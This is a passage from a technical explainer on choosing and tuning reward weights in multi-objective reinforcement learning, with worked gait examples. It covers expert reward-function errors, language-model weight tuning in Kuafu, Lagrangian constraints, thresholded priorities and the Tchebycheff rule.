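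A similar test compared four algorithms on 107 reward functions written by experts and found correlations between −0.08 and 0.25. One reward function produced 232,055 hunger-free steps over all of training with one algorithm and 107 with another. The researchers chose this pair because the gap was so large, so luck probably exaggerated it. The gap was still large in 30 further runs, with averages of about 139,000 and 15,000 steps.

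Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, an hour each to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. They then computed the best policy for each reward function and checked whether that policy also got the best possible score. Of the 30 reward functions, 25 passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The other 16, or 53 per cent, could teach the wrong behaviour.

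To measure overfitting, the researchers looked at the 22 people who had tried several reward functions and whose final choice passed the easier test. Fifteen of them (68 per cent) had rejected a reward function that clearly did better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms.

Most of the invalid reward functions failed for the same reason: the experts rated how good each situation was and forgot that rewards add up over time. One expert gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. Under this reward function, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink, earning 0.3 at every step, and never eat.

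One small game can't show how common these mistakes are with real robots, but the results are a good reason to recheck the weights after changing the algorithm or the discount factor. They also cast doubt on some comparisons between algorithms, since an algorithm may lose only because the researchers tuned the reward for its competitor.

### Leaving the tuning to a language model

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, describe a system called Kuafu, in which a language model adjusts the weights of fixed reward terms for robot arms. Kuafu trains a controller in four steps:

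1. The language model writes the task as a series of stages with conditions. For opening a drawer, one condition is that the gripper lines up with the handle.
2. A conventional planner tries to carry out these stages in simulation, and the language model corrects them until they work. After that, the conditions stay fixed.
3. A neural network learns to imitate the planner's successful attempts.
4. A second network learns small corrections to the first by reinforcement learning.

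The weights matter in the last step. Each condition j has a cost c_j, which falls as the robot gets closer to meeting it, and progress within a stage is

$$S = 1 - \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The score is one minus the weighted average of the penalties. If alignment has a penalty of 0.2 and distance a penalty of 0.8, equal weights give a score of 0.5. Tripling the weight on distance lowers the score to 0.35 and increases the robot's gain from moving closer. The robot earns a progress reward only when it beats its best score so far in that stage. The language model uses the training results to adjust the weights and the strength and maximum size of the corrections.

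Kuafu succeeded in 82.0 per cent of attempts, averaged over nine simulated tasks. Eureka, an older method in which a language model rewrites the whole reward function, succeeded in 12.9 per cent and used 3.9 times as much computing. Kuafu also learned from the planner, so this comparison doesn't show that adjusting weights is better than rewriting rewards. Without the imitation step, the same reward led to no successes. With imitation but only sparse rewards in the last step, the success rate was 35.7 per cent. The detailed reward therefore helped a great deal, but none of these comparisons isolates the effect of tuning its weights.

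The failed runs also show that limiting the size of each term doesn't stop one term from dominating. Without imitation, the robots often met the orientation conditions while moving away from the target position.

Automated reward design may overfit too. Eureka's best success rate during training averaged 18.2 per cent, compared with 12.9 per cent in the final evaluation. Wang and colleagues see this gap as a sign of overfitting, although choosing the best of up to five training rounds would also inflate the training figure.

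### Inferring weights from people's choices

People often find it easier to say which of two behaviours they prefer than to name a weight. The four gaits described earlier have these totals for speed and energy saving: A, a sprint (10, 0); B, a brisk walk (7, 6); C, a stroll (4, 7); and D, a near standstill (0, 10). If the owner prefers B to D, the weight on speed must be above 4/11. If the owner also prefers B to A, the weight must be below 2/3. A demonstration gives similar information, because someone who steers the robot at a brisk walk has in effect chosen B over the other three.

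Choices can also reveal that no weights will do, for example if the owner prefers C to both B and D.

A related approach, *inverse reward design*, treats the designer's reward function as evidence about the real goal rather than as its definition. Booth and colleagues argue that their study supports this approach, because many experts wrote reward functions that were right for some layouts but not others.

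### Constraints as weights that adjust themselves

Suppose the owner wants the robot to go as fast as possible with an average energy saving of at least 7. The designer could search for a weight that achieves this, or let the training algorithm find it. The standard method combines the goal and the limit in one formula, the *Lagrangian*:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V^\pi_{\text{speed}} + \lambda\,\big(V^\pi_{\text{energy}} - 7\big)$$

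The number λ, called the *multiplier*, is never negative. For any fixed λ, the best policy is the one with the highest weighted sum, with a weight of 1 on speed and λ on energy saving. After each round of training, the algorithm updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(7 - V^\pi_{\text{energy}})\big)$$

The weight on energy therefore rises when the robot saves too little and falls when it saves more than it has to. The step size η controls how fast the weight changes.

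In the example, the sprint is best when λ is below 0.5, the brisk walk from there to 1.75, and the near standstill above 1.75. Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 0.1, and each round of training finds the best policy exactly. The sprint misses the limit by 7, so λ jumps to 0.7. The brisk walk misses it by only 1, so λ then rises by 0.1 per round until it reaches 1.8. From there, training repeats the same four rounds forever:

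| Multiplier | Best policy | Energy saving | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | D, near standstill | 10 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | B, brisk walk | 6 | 1.6 |
| 1.6 | B, brisk walk | 6 | 1.7 |
| 1.7 | B, brisk walk | 6 | 1.8 |

The robot walks briskly in three rounds out of four, so its average over the cycle is a speed of 5.25 and an energy saving of exactly 7. This matches the 75:25 mixture of B and D, the best possible result if the limit applies only to the average. But at the end of training, the designer has a robot that either walks briskly and breaks the limit or hardly moves.

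A smaller step size brings the multiplier closer to 1.75, where B and D tie, but the policy still switches between them. The designer can save both policies and choose between them at random before each trip. If every trip must meet the limit, the best single gait is C, which no multiplier selects, for the same reason that no fixed weights select it.

The swings can be wider when a neural network takes time to respond. If the robot kept walking briskly for ten more rounds after λ passed 1.75, λ would rise by another full point.

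The balance point also shows the owner how much speed is lost when the limit is raised. At a multiplier of 1.75, each extra unit of required energy saving lowers the best average speed by 1.75 units. For example, raising the limit from 7 to 7.1 lowers that speed from 5.25 to 5.075.

When there are several limits, each needs its own multiplier. The multipliers normally stay fixed after training, whereas in AMOR a second policy can change the weights while the robot moves.

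### Priorities with thresholds

Another way to express the owner's wish is to say that energy saving comes first until it reaches 7, and only then does speed count. This rule is called *thresholded lexicographic ordering*. Dornheim (2022), in *gTLO*, gives the usual definition, which caps each predicted total at its threshold t_i:

$$\bar Q_i(s,a) = \min\big(Q_i(s,a),\; t_i\big)$$

The controller picks the action with the highest capped total for the most important objective, and breaks ties using the next objective. The last objective has no cap.

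If we apply this rule to whole gaits, the energy totals of A, B, C and D become 0, 6, 7 and 7. C and D tie, so the rule selects C because it is faster. The rule selects C for any threshold above 6 and up to 7, and D for higher thresholds up to 10.

However, the priority is absolute, so C would rank above a gait with a speed of 10 and an energy saving of 6.99, which most owners would probably prefer. The result can therefore depend heavily on the exact threshold.

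Applying the rule step by step is harder than applying it to whole gaits. If the robot has already saved 5 units on a trip, it needs only 2 more, but a controller that counts only future savings still applies the full threshold of 7. According to Dornheim, the method suits tasks that end after a limited time and give the thresholded rewards only on the last step. In other tasks, the designer could add the total so far to the state, as with an energy budget.

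The value estimates can also be too high. An earlier version of the method used HRA's update rule, which looks ahead to a different best action for each objective. This rule worked when the values were stored in small tables, but Dornheim found that its overestimates badly harmed learning with a neural network. His method, gTLO, considers only next actions that meet the thresholds of all the more important objectives. If no action does, it uses the one the controller would choose.

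The gTLO network also takes the thresholds as inputs, so users can change them without retraining. Older methods had to train a separate policy for each threshold. To test these older methods on Deep Sea Treasure, Dornheim set ten thresholds halfway between neighbouring treasure values, starting from zero. A designer with a new task wouldn't know where to put the thresholds.

### The Tchebycheff rule

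The *Tchebycheff rule* starts from an ideal point, which combines the best total for each objective, even if no single policy can achieve them all. It measures how far each policy falls short on each objective, multiplies the shortfalls by the weights, and picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest:

$$\min_\pi\; \max_i\; w_i\,\big(z_i - V_i^\pi\big)$$

Here z_i is the ideal total for objective i. With an ideal point of (10, 10) and weights of 1/3 on speed and 2/3 on energy saving, the four gaits compare as follows:

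| Policy | Weighted speed shortfall | Weighted energy shortfall | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, sprint | 0 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| B, brisk walk | 1 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| C, stroll | 2 | 2 | **2** |
| D, near standstill | 3.33 | 0 | 3.33 |

No weighted sum can select C, but the Tchebycheff rule selects it at any speed weight between about 0.23 and 0.40. The rule also selects each of the other three gaits over some range of weights. Qiu and colleagues prove in general that it can reach every policy on the Pareto front, including those in the front's dents.

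This advantage depends on whether the robot is allowed to choose between gaits at random. If it is, a mixture of two brisk walks for every near standstill has average totals of (4.67, 7.33) and a largest weighted shortfall of 1.78, which is smaller than C's. Unlike a weighted sum, the Tchebycheff rule selects one particular mixture, and changing the weights changes the proportions gradually. Qiu and colleagues therefore consider the rule easier to control.

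The rule can also rank a wasteful gait equal to a better one, because it uses only the largest weighted shortfall. At a speed weight of 0.38, C's largest weighted shortfall is 2.28, on speed. A gait with totals of (4, 6.5) has the same largest weighted shortfall, so the two tie, even though C saves more energy at the same speed.

Training with the rule is difficult because each update improves only the objective furthest behind, so the direction of training changes abruptly when another objective becomes the worst. Qiu and colleagues avoid this by rewriting the rule as a weighted sum whose weights change during training. Their algorithm alternates between improving the policy and moving weight to the objectives with the largest shortfalls, much as a multiplier rises when a limit is missed. It also has to learn the best possible total for each objective to find the ideal point. Qiu and colleagues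 prove that the number of training episodes needed grows roughly with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as many episodes. The proof covers only policies that may randomise, so it doesn't provide an efficient way to find C itself.

A *smooth Tchebycheff rule* replaces the maximum with a formula that takes every objective into account:

$$\min_\pi\; \mu \log \sum_i \exp\!\left(\frac{w_i(z_i - V_i^\pi)}{\mu}\right)$$

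It behaves like the original rule when μ is small and like a weighted sum when μ is large. With the weights from the table, it selects C when μ is 1. When μ is 10, it selects D, as the weighted sum does.

### What the Tchebycheff rule achieved in training

Murillo-González and colleagues compared these rules on their searching robot, using eight sets of weights and five random seeds. With ordinary PPO, the weighted sum reached a hypervolume of 0.199 and the plain Tchebycheff rule only 0.122. The Tchebycheff rule's ability to reach dents in the Pareto front did not help here, probably because its training was less stable.

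The paper's method, PASTA, adjusts μ during training. It starts with a large μ and gradually lowers it, but raises it when the objectives' policy updates conflict. PASTA also removes the conflicting parts of these updates, much as GCR-PPO does, and uses a separate value output for each objective. The table shows the hypervolume for each value of μ, first with ordinary PPO and then with PASTA's other changes.

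| μ | Ordinary PPO | With PASTA's other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.125 | 0.276 |
| 0.1 | 0.140 | 0.278 |
| 0.5 | 0.165 | 0.280 |
| 1 | 0.187 | 0.281 |
| 5 | 0.192 | 0.290 |
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.262 |
| Adjusted during training | – | 0.291 |

PASTA's hypervolume of 0.291 is well above the weighted sum's 0.199, but most of the gain seems to come from the other changes. At a μ of 10, where the rule is close to a weighted sum, those changes raise the hypervolume from 0.200 to 0.262. Without the step that removes conflicts, PASTA reaches only 0.187. Raising μ in response to conflicts made no clear difference to the hypervolume, which was 0.295 when μ only decreased gradually.

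The policy update, as described in the paper's main text, adds up the changes for the separate objectives without multiplying them by the weights, so the weights affect only the critic's training. This could explain why μ matters so little in the last column. The experiment therefore supports handling conflicts between objectives more than it supports the Tchebycheff rule.

### What happens to the explanations

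A controller can still learn a component value for each objective under any of these rules, as gTLO does. But only a weighted sum lets us add up the differences between two options to see why the controller chose one over the other.

Constraints change this the least. At any given multiplier, the controller still maximises a weighted sum, so a reward difference explanation still works if it uses the multiplier from the end of training as the weight. In the oscillating example, B has the higher weighted sum at a multiplier of 1.7, but D does at 1.8.

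Under a threshold rule, the score differences between two options can favour the one the rule rejects. C scores 3 points lower than B on speed and 1 point higher on energy saving, so at equal weights the differences add up to −2, yet the rule chooses C. The correct explanation is that B misses the energy threshold and C doesn't, so speed makes no difference to the choice between them.

With the Tchebycheff rule, the explanation has to include the largest weighted shortfall for each option. In the table of shortfalls, B loses to C because B's energy shortfall is 2.67. Making B faster wouldn't help, even if it matched the sprint's speed of 10. A chart of component values would show a large speed advantage for B that had no effect on the decision.
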